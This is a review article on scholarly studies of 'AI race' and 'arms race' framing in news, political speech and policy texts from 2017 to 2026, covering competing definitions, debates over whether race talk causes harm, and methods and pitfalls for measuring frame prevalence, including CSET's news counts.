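# Studies of AI race rhetoric in news, politics and Chinese media, 2017–2026

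## Race language about AI and why scholars study it

Since about 2017, politicians, company executives and journalists have often described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China. Scholars of communication, politics and international relations study this language in news articles, speeches, government strategies and company submissions. They ask when it became more common, who uses it and how it affects policy. Whether the two countries are actually racing is a separate question, but it is hard to keep out of the research.

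The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, noted in 2019 that the "AI arms race" was becoming a more common frame in public discussion. By 2026, this framing had reached the top of the US government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as one sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

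### Competition, race, arms race, Cold War

Speakers often swap these four terms for one another, but each carries its own assumptions.

"Competition" carries the fewest assumptions. It means only that rivals want some of the same things. Several of them may do well, the contest has no set end, and nobody has to threaten anybody. The defence analyst Paul Scharre used the word this way in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, describing an "adoption competition" between the American and Chinese militaries over which organisational culture can put AI to use.

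The word "race" implies a finish line and a winner. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Cruz in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* and object to the race metaphor. They point out that the space race ended when somebody planted a flag on the Moon, whereas AI capabilities keep accumulating and rivals keep copying them.

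An "arms race" is a contest between states that build weapons against each other, so the term implies the possible use of force. *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) starts from the candidate Andrew Yang's remark in a 2019 Democratic presidential debate that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), traces the idea to the naval rivalry between Britain and its European competitors in the late 19th century, then to the rearmament of the 1930s and the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. An arms race can go on for decades without a finish line, because each side builds to match the other.

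"Cold War" is the broadest of the four terms. It suggests two hostile blocs, a rivalry that extends beyond technology to trade and diplomacy, and a constant threat of force without direct fighting. A project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy uses the term this way when it offers alternatives for "actors hoping to avoid an AI Cold War or AI arms race".

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports broad agreement among scholars that "arms race" is the wrong name for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a particular weapon. These scholars accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. Schmid, Lambach and colleagues (2025), in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, describe a middle ground where governments treat innovation as a contribution to national security and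 mix economic and security interests with a concern for status. They find that countries in this situation have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely take them.

Scholars call a way of presenting an issue a *frame*. A frame selects some aspects of the issue and so suggests a cause, a judgement or a remedy. Cruz, for example, focuses on America's position relative to China, treats falling behind as the danger, and presents lighter regulation as the remedy. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) argues that a strong metaphor highlights some features of its subject and makes it difficult to discuss the subject in other terms. On that account, "race" draws attention to competition and away from cooperation.

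*Race framing* means presenting AI development as a contest that one actor wins and another loses, and "arms race" is its military form. A *competition frame* is broader. When researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded news articles for this frame, they included rivalry between companies as well as between states. An increase in competition framing therefore does not necessarily mean more talk of beating China.

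### The events on the timeline

The phrase "AI arms race" was in use before 2017. In a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, prominent AI and robotics researchers asked whether humanity would start "a global AI arms race" or prevent one. But researchers who track the language over time mostly organize their timelines around a few later events.

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Paul Triolo, in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, links those controls to a shift in American concern from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China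 in particular. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers, four months after OpenAI's first model of that kind. Commentators promptly called R1's release a "Sputnik moment". In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".

### Can the talk do harm by itself?

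Much of this literature starts from a short conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). In it, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of the race narrative, two subjects that people usually discuss together. The dangers they considered included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what AI researchers could do about those dangers, and looked for alternatives to the race narrative that might encourage collaboration. The paper jointly won the best paper award at the 2018 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society.

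Race language can have such effects even if nobody is racing, partly by influencing the speaker's own side. An official who believes a rival is about to pull ahead will tend to see testing as lost time. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denies that an AI arms race exists but still considers the perception of one dangerous, because it may lead competitors to skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Chatham House (2023), the London policy institute, sees a similar pressure on ethical rules. States might sidestep them if gaining an advantage seemed urgent enough, or keep them only as a means of getting ahead.

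The other route is through the rival's reaction. Arbel and Tokson describe it using the security dilemma, a standard idea from international relations. One state's defensive measures look like threats to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. If American leaders say they are in a race and invest accordingly, Chinese leaders may take the investment as a sign of hostile intent and speed up, which gives the Americans new evidence that they were right. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), but that it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

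These arguments describe only plausible mechanisms. Showing that a particular speech led a laboratory to drop a particular test would require evidence from inside that laboratory.

People may talk about an AI race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accept this, writing that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", with companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff accepted their warning about the narrative but added that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself". In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. An analysis from oiip, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls AI "genuinely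 first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. If that is right, race language is mostly accurate description, and softer language would mislead the public about the stakes.

Although Ó hÉigeartaigh later hardened his position, the two camps disagree less than it seems. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the story of two superpowers racing to dominate the world through AI started out as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. But he also accepts that companies, most of them with American headquarters, are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). He and Ferguson therefore agree that companies are racing but disagree about whether the superpowers are. Diehl and Lambach, two researchers in Frankfurt, take a position in the middle, arguing that there is clearly a competition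 for AI but that it is not a classic arms race.

On her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going fast is each player's best selfish move. The word "race" tends to hide this distinction. Speakers use the word to justify imposing heavy burdens on other people or giving up on coordination, but only the second situation could excuse either.

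### Describing a race and promoting one

Describing a race means claiming that certain actors are trying to beat each other to something, which may be true or false. Promoting a race means urging one's own side to compete, or using that claim to win support for a measure. A single sentence can do both, as Cruz's did, and a speaker can promote a race while describing it accurately.

Lewis, in his CEPA essay, says that people who declare an arms race are usually making a political argument. They may want a bigger budget, a way to attack whoever is in office, or action against something they see as a danger. In 2018, for example, Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, called for more investment while saying that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it", as Scharre recounts. The signatories of the 2015 letter used the phrase "arms race" to argue against autonomous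 weapons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that officials and AI firms also use national-security rhetoric strategically, to present weaker regulation as a temporary sacrifice for a lasting lead.

### Why counting words cannot settle it

If newspapers printed "AI race" twice as often in 2025 as in 2020, the count alone would not show why. Competition may have intensified, and journalists reported it. Politicians and lobbyists may have pushed the phrase while the competition stayed much the same. Or the talk may have come first, and the rivals reacted to it. The timeline is little help because its events are both moves in the competition and occasions for talk. R1 was a real sign that a Chinese laboratory had mastered a new technique, but it also helped people who were already arguing that America must hurry.

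To tell these cases apart, the researcher would also need to measure the competition itself, and there is no agreed way to do that. Observers of past arms races could count battleships or missiles, but Lewis complains that there are so many statistics about AI that a careful selection can support any story. The available evidence comes from what governments do, which newspaper text would not reveal. Rendall and colleagues note that the present rivalry lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget, too small a share to suggest a spending race.

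A search for "arms race" will find both Yang's warning and Pascal and Hwang's article, whose title uses the phrase to reject it. Researchers have tried to separate the two with methods ranging from human coders to language models, with varying success. Even a perfect count would measure only how common the framing is. Researchers could still use it to date a rise, compare newspapers and identify the heaviest users, which would help show who is promoting a race, even if it could not show whether they are right.

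### Two ways of studying the language

Most of the research uses one of two methods. In *content analysis*, researchers sort a body of texts, called the *corpus*, into defined categories by fixed rules so that they can count the texts in each. In *critical discourse analysis*, they read texts closely to examine how wording builds identities, threats and justifications, and whom that serves.

Yang's sentence shows how content analysis and discourse analysis differ. A content analyst would give it a few labels, say "race framing", "military form" and "United States behind China", and do the same for several thousand others. A discourse analyst would examine its wording. "Losing" presupposes that a race is on, and "right now" suggests there is little time to deliberate. The sentence also puts listeners on one side of a contest, even if they had never thought of AI as one. A second group of researchers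 can check the results of counting, but counting treats very different sentences as equal. Close reading recovers those differences, though a sceptic can always ask whether the chosen passages are typical.

Many of the scholars who do close readings, and some of those who use counts, also borrow the concept of *securitisation* from international relations. A speaker securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave a near-textbook example when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Race framing and securitisation often occur together, but they are different. A government can race for prestige, or treat AI as a grave danger without mentioning a rival.

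*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which concepts the European Union, the United States and China link together in their official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. All three write about safety, but the European texts present AI as a product to certify, the American ones as a system to optimise, and the Chinese ones as part of the infrastructure that the state governs. Simply comparing how often each government uses the word "safety" would therefore miss differences in what it means.

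## How researchers detect and count race framing

To find out whether race framing has become more common, a researcher has to define the frame, choose a corpus, write labelling instructions, label the texts, check the labels and decide what to divide the total by. There is no standard way to do this. Zhumadilov, in *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, notes that methods for measuring political frames "vary and remain contested". A different choice at any step can change the measured trend, sometimes by more than news coverage itself changed.

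### What counts as a race

In CSET's *Mainframes*, a text uses the competition frame if it describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), working under contract to CSET, tried to automate the search for this frame. Their examples show that applying the definition takes many small judgments. They count a sentence about a "great power rivalry" over technological supremacy, and one reporting that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook and IBM in speech-processing competitions. They exclude a sentence about the US-China trade war because it is not about AI, and one about a company "under fire" from the US government because it describes the actions of only one side. They also count a sentence about China "outpacing" other countries in 5G, which another team could reasonably have excluded because 5G is a mobile-phone technology.

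Ghosh and Loustaunau demonstrate their program on five paragraphs, all of which human coders had marked as using the race frame. None mentions rivalry between states. In one, a commentator says that Amazon is far ahead of everybody else in AI. In another, carmakers compete for engineers. A third describes robots failing to climb out of their cars at a robotics contest.

### Which texts, and what instructions

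Researchers must next decide what counts as an article about AI. Ghosh and Loustaunau accepted any article that mentioned AI or a related keyword, even once. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, searched British newspapers for articles with "generative AI" or a variant in the headline or opening lines. This stricter rule selects articles that focus on the technology, but it excludes, for example, a trade story that first mentions Chinese AI in the tenth paragraph, where race language might well appear. The looser rule includes that story, but also many reports about companies. According to CSET's *Contending Frames*, many articles about AI are straightforward financial reporting. Including them lowers the share of articles that contain race framing.

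Duplicates also affect the count. The British search returned 320 articles on generative AI, and a quarter of them were copies. If forty newspapers print the same agency story, a researcher studying what journalists write should count it once, but one studying what readers see might prefer to count all forty copies.

The result also depends on whether the researcher counts articles or paragraphs, because an article count gives a passing mention of an "AI race" the same weight as a long essay on beating China. In the corpus that Ghosh and Loustaunau used, coders found the competition frame in 942 of 14,072 AI articles, or 6.7%. Those articles averaged about 23 paragraphs, of which fewer than two contained the frame. If the other articles were of similar length, only about 0.5% of all paragraphs contained it.

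Researchers write their rulings into a *codebook*, a set of definitions and instructions for the coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three political scientists labelled texts for references to an adversary's domestic politics, first with a thin codebook and then with one that had clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance on mixed cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

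A codebook for race framing needs a rule for texts like Pascal and Hwang's, which use the phrase "arms race" to reject it. It could count them as race framing, exclude them, or give them their own label. Any of these would work, but without a rule, coders will disagree about the same articles. Studies of Chinese texts also need a rule for which Chinese terms count as "race".

### How to tell whether the labels are right

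Suppose a method has flagged some articles as containing the frame, and careful readers have labelled a sample of the same articles. Two measures describe the method's errors:

Precision = correctly flagged texts ÷ all flagged texts

Recall = correctly flagged texts ÷ all texts that really contain the frame

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. Improving one usually worsens the other. One of the classifiers that Ghosh and Loustaunau tested had a precision of 1.0, because everything it flagged contained the frame, but its recall was 0.01. Many papers report the F1 score, which rewards a balance between the two and is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). That classifier's F1 score was 0.02.

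False alarms are a particular problem when the frame is rare. If 5% of articles contain it, a method that finds all of them but also flags 5% of the rest will be wrong about nearly half of the articles it flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about counting rule-breaking posts. For rare categories, the false-alarm rate affects the estimate more than recall does, and researchers have to check many texts outside the category to measure it well.

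Rarity also flatters simple measures of agreement. Two coders who mark hardly anything will agree on most texts whatever they are doing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If one coder marks a share *a* of the texts and the other a share *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers treat 0.6 as the minimum acceptable value.

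Ghosh and Loustaunau report raw agreement between their human coders, 97% for articles and 87% for paragraphs, but not kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Agreement on articles still looks good after that correction. If both coders marked 6.7% of articles, they would agree on 87.5% by chance, so kappa would be about 0.76. Coders marked about 7% of paragraphs, so chance agreement there is also about 87%, which would put kappa near zero. That is hard to believe for coders using a shared guide, so the 87% may cover only paragraphs that at least one coder had marked.

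### People compared with programs

Researchers label texts in four main ways: they have people read them, search for words from a list (called a dictionary), train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled, or give a large language model written instructions to follow, much as a person would. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that studies of AI news have mostly relied either on people reading fewer than 1,000 articles or on automatic methods such as dictionaries. The paper aims to improve on these studies with newer tools.

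*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared three of the four methods on the same articles, drawn from American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. One of its seven frames, "global relations", is loosely related to race framing. It covers whether countries should cooperate or put their own interests first. The table gives kappa for whether an article was really about mpox, then for all seven frames on average, then for global relations alone.

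| Coder | About mpox? | Seven frames | Global relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Two people, second round | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Naive Bayes (ignores word order) | 0.90 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| BERT (reads words in context) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
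| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Every method worked on the first question, which can mostly be answered by counting the word "monkeypox". Frames were much harder to detect. Naive Bayes agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, but its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28. It was useless on the global relations frame, which human coders also struggled with until they had discussed their disagreements.

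The comparison somewhat favours the human coders. Kunjar and colleagues used the labels from one of the two coders to score the other coder and the programs, and the programs could not join the discussion between rounds. Even so, a frame about international rivalry is likely to be one of the harder ones to count.

### Why dictionaries travel badly

A dictionary search takes little work, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. The method, which CSET also used, suits race framing better than most frames because the stock phrases are so distinctive. But a word list ignores context. Graves-Sandriman searched for 235 words and phrases and then checked every article by hand to remove misleading matches. This improves precision, but the search still misses articles that describe a race in words not on the list.

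A dictionary that works on one kind of text can also fail on another. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, when they measured how partisan American television news is. Their subject was not race framing, but many dictionary studies use the same method. They took the 1,000 two-word phrases that most strongly separated Republicans from Democrats in congressional speeches, then built a model that predicts how conservative a legislator is from how often he or she uses them.

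The model's predictions correlated with legislators' actual scores at 0.849 on congressional data it had not seen, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On 250 television news segments that three trained assistants had rated, the correlation was 0.225. The team had kept only phrases that also occurred at least 20 times in the television transcripts, so the phrases did appear on television, but they were a poor guide to the speaker's side there, which the first test alone would not have shown.

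GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored 0.92 on the same 250 segments. A second word-based method, which compared cable news directly with broadcast news, scored 0.819 on the 224 segments it could score. Word counting can therefore work on television, but the word patterns learned from Congress did not carry over. Similarly, a list of race phrases drawn from Senate hearings could fail on technology journalism, and a list from 2018 could fail on articles from 2025. Researchers can only find out by labeling some of the new texts by hand and comparing the results.

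### RheFrameDetect, an early classifier

Ghosh and Loustaunau described their program as the first to detect the competition frame automatically from start to finish. Human coders labelled about 19,000 articles from 2012 to 2019, taken from Reuters, Defense One, Foreign Affairs and the LexisNexis database. The program first searches each article for AI keywords. It then checks whether the article contains the frame, then which paragraphs contain it, and finally which words express it. To check whether an article contains the frame, the program converts the text into several hundred numbers that represent its content. A classifier trained on the coders' labels uses these numbers to predict whether the frame is present.

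The second step did not work well. Articles without the frame outnumbered those with it 14 to 1, and the best F1 for finding the frame was 0.33. One of the two classifiers that reached this score had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.24, so it missed about three quarters of the articles with the frame.

The reported share of AI articles using the frame would have depended on the choice of classifier. Coders found the frame in 6.7% of AI articles. Judging by its precision and recall, the classifier just described would have flagged about 3%. Another, with a recall of 0.67 but a precision of 0.17, would have flagged about 26%.

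Paragraph detection scored far higher than article detection. The best model had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.81. It probably helped that the model learned from the exact words coders had marked as well as from their yes-or-no labels. But coders labelled paragraphs only in articles where they had already found the frame, so the test apparently left out the 93% of AI articles without it. In real use, the article step would come first and discard most of the relevant articles. If the two steps' errors are independent, together they would find only about a fifth of the paragraphs that contain the frame.

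### Can language models replace the coders?

Language models have made it practical to classify collections of text that would be too expensive to label by hand. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested how well 59 models sorted 1,000 invented social-media posts about academic research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97–99% of the time, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used Google's Gemini to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents by how each side described the other.

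The 97–99% figure is a best case, though. The reference labels came from three leading models, and Haman kept only posts on which all three agreed, so ambiguous posts were left out of the test. Such a filter tends to remove articles that quote arms-race talk sceptically or half endorse it.

In a harder test, Nakamura and colleagues took one labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and gave 100 texts per task to 13 language models and three doctoral students, with identical codebooks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, agreement among the students fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The texts that were hard for the models also tended to be hard for people, including experts. In two of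 the tasks, experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

One of the 14 tasks was to spot the securitisation of climate change, probably the closest to the AI race literature. The students gave matching labels 87% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.43 because the category was rare.

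Researchers disagree mainly over whether to treat human labels as the right answer. Kunjar and colleagues do, and by that standard the models still fall short. Nakamura and colleagues reply that when careful people disagree about a text, there may be no right answer. But their student coders had no training and never discussed hard cases, and the researchers accept that a trained team would probably do better. Agreement between the two mpox coders rose from 0.57 to 0.84 between rounds, but this could be because they had settled on conventions that are not in the codebook and that a third person could not reproduce.

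Both have a point, but they imply much the same for a study of race framing. Current models seem about as good as careful readers who have only the codebook, so researchers should focus on the codebook. Where several models disagree about an article, a person should read it. The mpox study is older, and its strongest model was Claude Sonnet 4, whereas Nakamura and colleagues included models released up to April 2026.

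With language models, a researcher can rerun the whole corpus using another model or a reworded prompt in an afternoon and keep whichever result looks best, a risk that mostly does not arise with human coders. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how such choices can lead to wrong conclusions, whether or not the researcher intends to mislead. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cautions that agreement achieved under a carefully engineered procedure may not carry over to a looser one. It also criticizes several published tests for not reporting how well the human coders agreed with each other, since a model's score means little without that figure. Companies also keep updating and withdrawing their models, so a study that does not name the exact version may be impossible to repeat.

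### From flagged articles to prevalence

Even a well-tested method gives only a count of flagged articles, which researchers still have to turn into an estimate of prevalence. For example, a keyword search covering two years of news could give a misleading picture of how prevalence changed if, in the second year, journalists wrote twice as much about AI and started using new phrases that were not on the keyword list.

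| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged articles | 300 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flagged share | 3% | 2.5% |
| Articles that contain the frame | 480 | 1,000 |
| True share | 4.8% | 5% |

In year one, 80% of the 300 flagged articles really contain the frame, which makes 240. Since the search finds only half of such articles, there must be 480 in all, or 4.8% of the total. In general:

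True share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

In year two the same steps give 500 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 articles, or 5%.

Researchers can measure race framing as a number of articles or as a share of AI coverage, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If the number of articles with race framing rises from 300 to 500 while all AI coverage doubles from 10,000 articles to 20,000, the number rises by 67% but the share falls from 3% to 2.5%. The share is the better guide to how journalists frame AI, and the number to how often readers come across the frame.

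The correction works only if the researcher measures recall again in year two. Reusing year one's recall of 0.5 would give an estimate of 4% for year two, making a slight rise look like a fall. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses a language model to label more than 17 million tweets and corrects the monthly totals with a set of human labels. It applies the whole set to every month and states that this assumes the classifier's errors stay constant over the period. That assumption seems risky for AI news, because the vocabulary changes whenever a model like DeepSeek's R1 is released.

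Measuring recall is also harder than the table suggests. In year one, 240 of the 9,700 articles that the search did not flag contained the frame. A researcher who read a random 400 of the 9,700 would expect to find about ten with the frame, but could easily find six or fourteen. Six would imply a true share of 3.9%, and fourteen would imply 5.8%. A check of that size could not distinguish 4.8% from 5%, so the researcher could conclude only that no change was detectable.

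Errors also distort comparisons between groups of texts. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give the example of a value that appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% in news. A classifier that finds half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences will report 11.3% and 7.7%. The average of the two is nearly right, but the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.6. The same would happen in a comparison between two newspapers or two years.

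They also tested a real classifier against expert labels for 14,569 sentences. Like most classifiers, it gives each text a probability, and the researcher picks the cut-off above which a text counts. With the default cut-off, it undercounted cases by 39%. With cut-offs chosen for the best F1, the score that most papers report, it overcounted them by 28%. A small language model, Gemma-2-9B, reversed the direction of one of the differences between manifestos and news.

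Correcting for the classifier's average error rates did not reliably help, because it made different errors in different groups. For some comparisons, the correction inflated the gaps almost fourfold. Labelling some texts by hand in every group and correcting each group separately worked best. With this method, Yeste and Rosso recovered 86% of the statistically significant differences between languages, compared with 49% from plain counts. For the clearest differences, about 20 labelled documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts.

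## Counts of competition framing in English-language news, 2012–2020

The main yearly counts of race framing in English-language news come from two CSET studies by Andrew Imbrie, James Dunham, Rebecca Gelles and Catherine Aiken, *Mainframes* (August 2020) and *Contending Frames* (May 2021). In both, the number of articles that present AI as a competition rose, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. That was two years before China's national AI plan and Putin's remark about ruling the world, where accounts of the AI race often begin.

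### Three outlets, 2012–2019

Wired, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal all ran headlines in 2017 or 2018 announcing an AI arms race, and CSET wanted to know how well such headlines represented elite opinion. Its team searched more than 4,000 English-language articles for the competition frame, which included a "battle for talent" between employers as well as an "arms race" or a "Sputnik moment". The articles came from the news agency Reuters, the American military-affairs site Defense One and the magazine Foreign Affairs.

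They also recorded the purpose of each use. *Motivation* meant using the frame to argue for a change, *explanation* meant using it to describe the state of the world, and *critique* meant attacking the frame itself. Senator Cruz's call to outrace China would be motivation, a report that carmakers are fighting over engineers would be explanation, and Pascal and Hwang's article would be critique. The counts therefore include texts that reject the phrase "arms race", labeled as critique.

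Explanation was the most common purpose, though the shares of motivation and critique grew. Both were more common in Defense One, which mixes analysis and opinion with news, than in Reuters. Their growth could therefore be due to Defense One supplying more of the AI articles in later years, even if no outlet changed how it wrote about AI.

Among Americans, articles most often linked motivational uses of the frame to people in the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Among foreign institutions, they most often linked such uses to the French and Russian governments. Many of these people had budgets or strategies to promote, which fits Lewis's view that race talk is usually a tool for winning support. But these links are weaker evidence than a record of who said what.

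CSET took the falling share of competition framing after 2015 as a sign that reporting on AI had become "more sophisticated and diverse". Coverage may have become more diverse, but a falling share shows only that other kinds of AI article increased faster. Those could have been product announcements as easily as careful reporting.

### A larger corpus and a 20-character rule

For the second study, CSET switched to keyword searches, which it wrote after annotating a sample of 10,000 articles from the LexisNexis news database. The new corpus held 7.9 million articles published from 2012 to 2020 by 325 American sources, including national papers, trade publications and newswires. Of these articles, 125,567 mentioned "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

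The team compared the competition frame with three others: "killer robots" (weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision), "world without work" (AI replacing human labour) and "economic gold rush" (AI generating enormous wealth). Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6% of those that mentioned AI, used any of the four. The competition frame appeared in 1,702 articles, world without work in 688, economic gold rush in 670 and killer robots in 480. These add up to more than 3,207 because some articles used more than one frame.

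An article counted as using the competition frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters, or about three words, of a term such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry" or "superiority". This rule includes "the battle for supremacy in AI", which has 18 characters between "battle" and "AI", but excludes "the battle between Washington and Beijing over AI", although the second phrase is the clearer example of the frame.

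The short distance excludes articles that mention AI in one paragraph and a trade conflict in another. But the rule, as CSET describes it, would still count "AI helps doctors battle cancer" or a notice about an "AI competition" for students.

The other frames had looser rules. Most of their key terms could appear anywhere in an article that mentioned AI, and some were very broad, such as "autonomy" for the "killer robots" frame and "livelihoods" for the "world without work" frame. CSET dropped "terminator" because it produced too many false matches, but the finding that the competition frame "predominates" still depends partly on how broad each list was. Comparing one frame across years is more reliable because its list stays the same.

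### More uses, but not a larger share

The search found 728 uses of the competition frame in 2020, about two a day and almost as many as the other three frames combined. The raw count had risen sharply, with 2020 accounting for 43% of all the frame's uses since 2012.

But the 728 articles were only 1.3% of the AI articles from 2020, so the corpus must have contained about 56,000 AI articles from that year, roughly 45% of the nine-year total. Subtracting the 2020 figures from the nine-year totals gives an average for 2012–2019.

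| Frame | Uses, 2012–2019 | Uses, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2012–2019 | Share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 974 | 728 | about 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 333 | 337 | about 0.5% | 0.6% |
| World without work | 387 | 301 | about 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 384 | 96 | about 0.6% | 0.2% |

The count of competition framing rose because the corpus contained far more articles about AI. Journalists and publicists writing about AI were no more likely than before to describe it as a competition. Brantner and Saurwein, as cited in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), found similarly lopsided growth in coverage, with about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 appearing in articles from 2018.

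CSET lists competition among the frames whose share increased from 2012 to 2020, but a few lines later it reports that the share peaked in 2015, declined and then levelled out. Both can be true if the share was lower in 2012 than in 2020. In that case, the increase comes from comparing 2020 with a year that probably had few AI articles, and it doesn't show how the share changed after 2017, when the race was supposedly intensifying.

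The 2015 peak needs similar caution. In a year with 3,000 AI articles, thirty extra stories raise the share by one percentage point, whereas in 2020 it would have taken about 560. One well-publicised event could therefore have produced the peak. An obvious candidate is the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which warned of "a global AI arms race". Any article that quoted those words would have satisfied the 20-character rule.

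The killer robots frame also peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. CSET notes that this coincided with increased activity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but does not examine whether the same publicity lifted the competition frame. If it did, some of that year's record use of "race" language came from people trying to prevent a race. The second study did not code purpose, so its totals cannot show whether this happened.

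### Did general news outlets converge on the frame?

CSET concluded from the two studies together that specialist foreign-policy outlets had become more varied in how they discussed AI, while outlets for general readers "appear to have converged around the Competition frame". It suggested that a hardening of specialist opinion between 2012 and 2015 might have spread to the wider public, and warned that convergence could undermine international cooperation on standards, testing and safety.

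The evidence for this is weak. Among all uses of the four frames, competition accounted for 47% before 2020 and 50% in 2020. The economic gold rush frame rose more, from 16% to 23%, while killer robots fell from 18% to 7%. The comparison with specialist outlets is also between a small annotated corpus and a large one searched by keyword, so any difference could come from the method.

The timing also does not show that one group influenced the other, since the peak falls in the same year in both studies. To show that specialists led, a researcher would need to apply one method to both kinds of outlet and find that the rise came first in the specialist ones.

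More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four frames. CSET inferred that policymakers might still have room to shape public discussion. That inference fits poorly with the idea that the general press had already settled on framing AI as a competition.

### "AI arms race" on Google

By contrast, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding called the idea of a US-China AI arms race "ubiquitous" in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review essay published in Foreign Affairs in November 2018. They wrote that a Google search for "AI arms race" would have found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and found more than 50,000 by the time of writing, and that LexisNexis was adding an article on the subject almost every week.

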